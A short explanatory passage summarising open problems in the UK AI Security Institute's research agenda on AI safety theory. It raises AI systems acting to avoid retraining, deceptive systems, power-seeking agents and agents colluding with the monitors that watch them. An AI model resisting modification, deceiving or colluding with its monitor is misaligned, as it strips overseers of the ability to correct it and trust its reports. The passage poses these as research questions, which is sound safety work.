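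The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists further open problems in its research agenda. Standard theory takes a participant's aims as given, but a developer can retrain an AI system in response to what it does, and a system that knows this may act to avoid modification. AISI asks how that would affect debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. It also asks whether limiting the form of a deceptive system's messages could lead it to reveal more, and how much less useful an agent would be if a developer trained it to disregard the future to give it less reason to seek power.

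AISI also wants to know how to stop an agent from colluding with the agent that monitors it, and what exactly it means for two AI models to be independent. Agents that can read each other's code may be able to make commitments that people can't, so the usual definitions of equilibrium may not predict what they will do.
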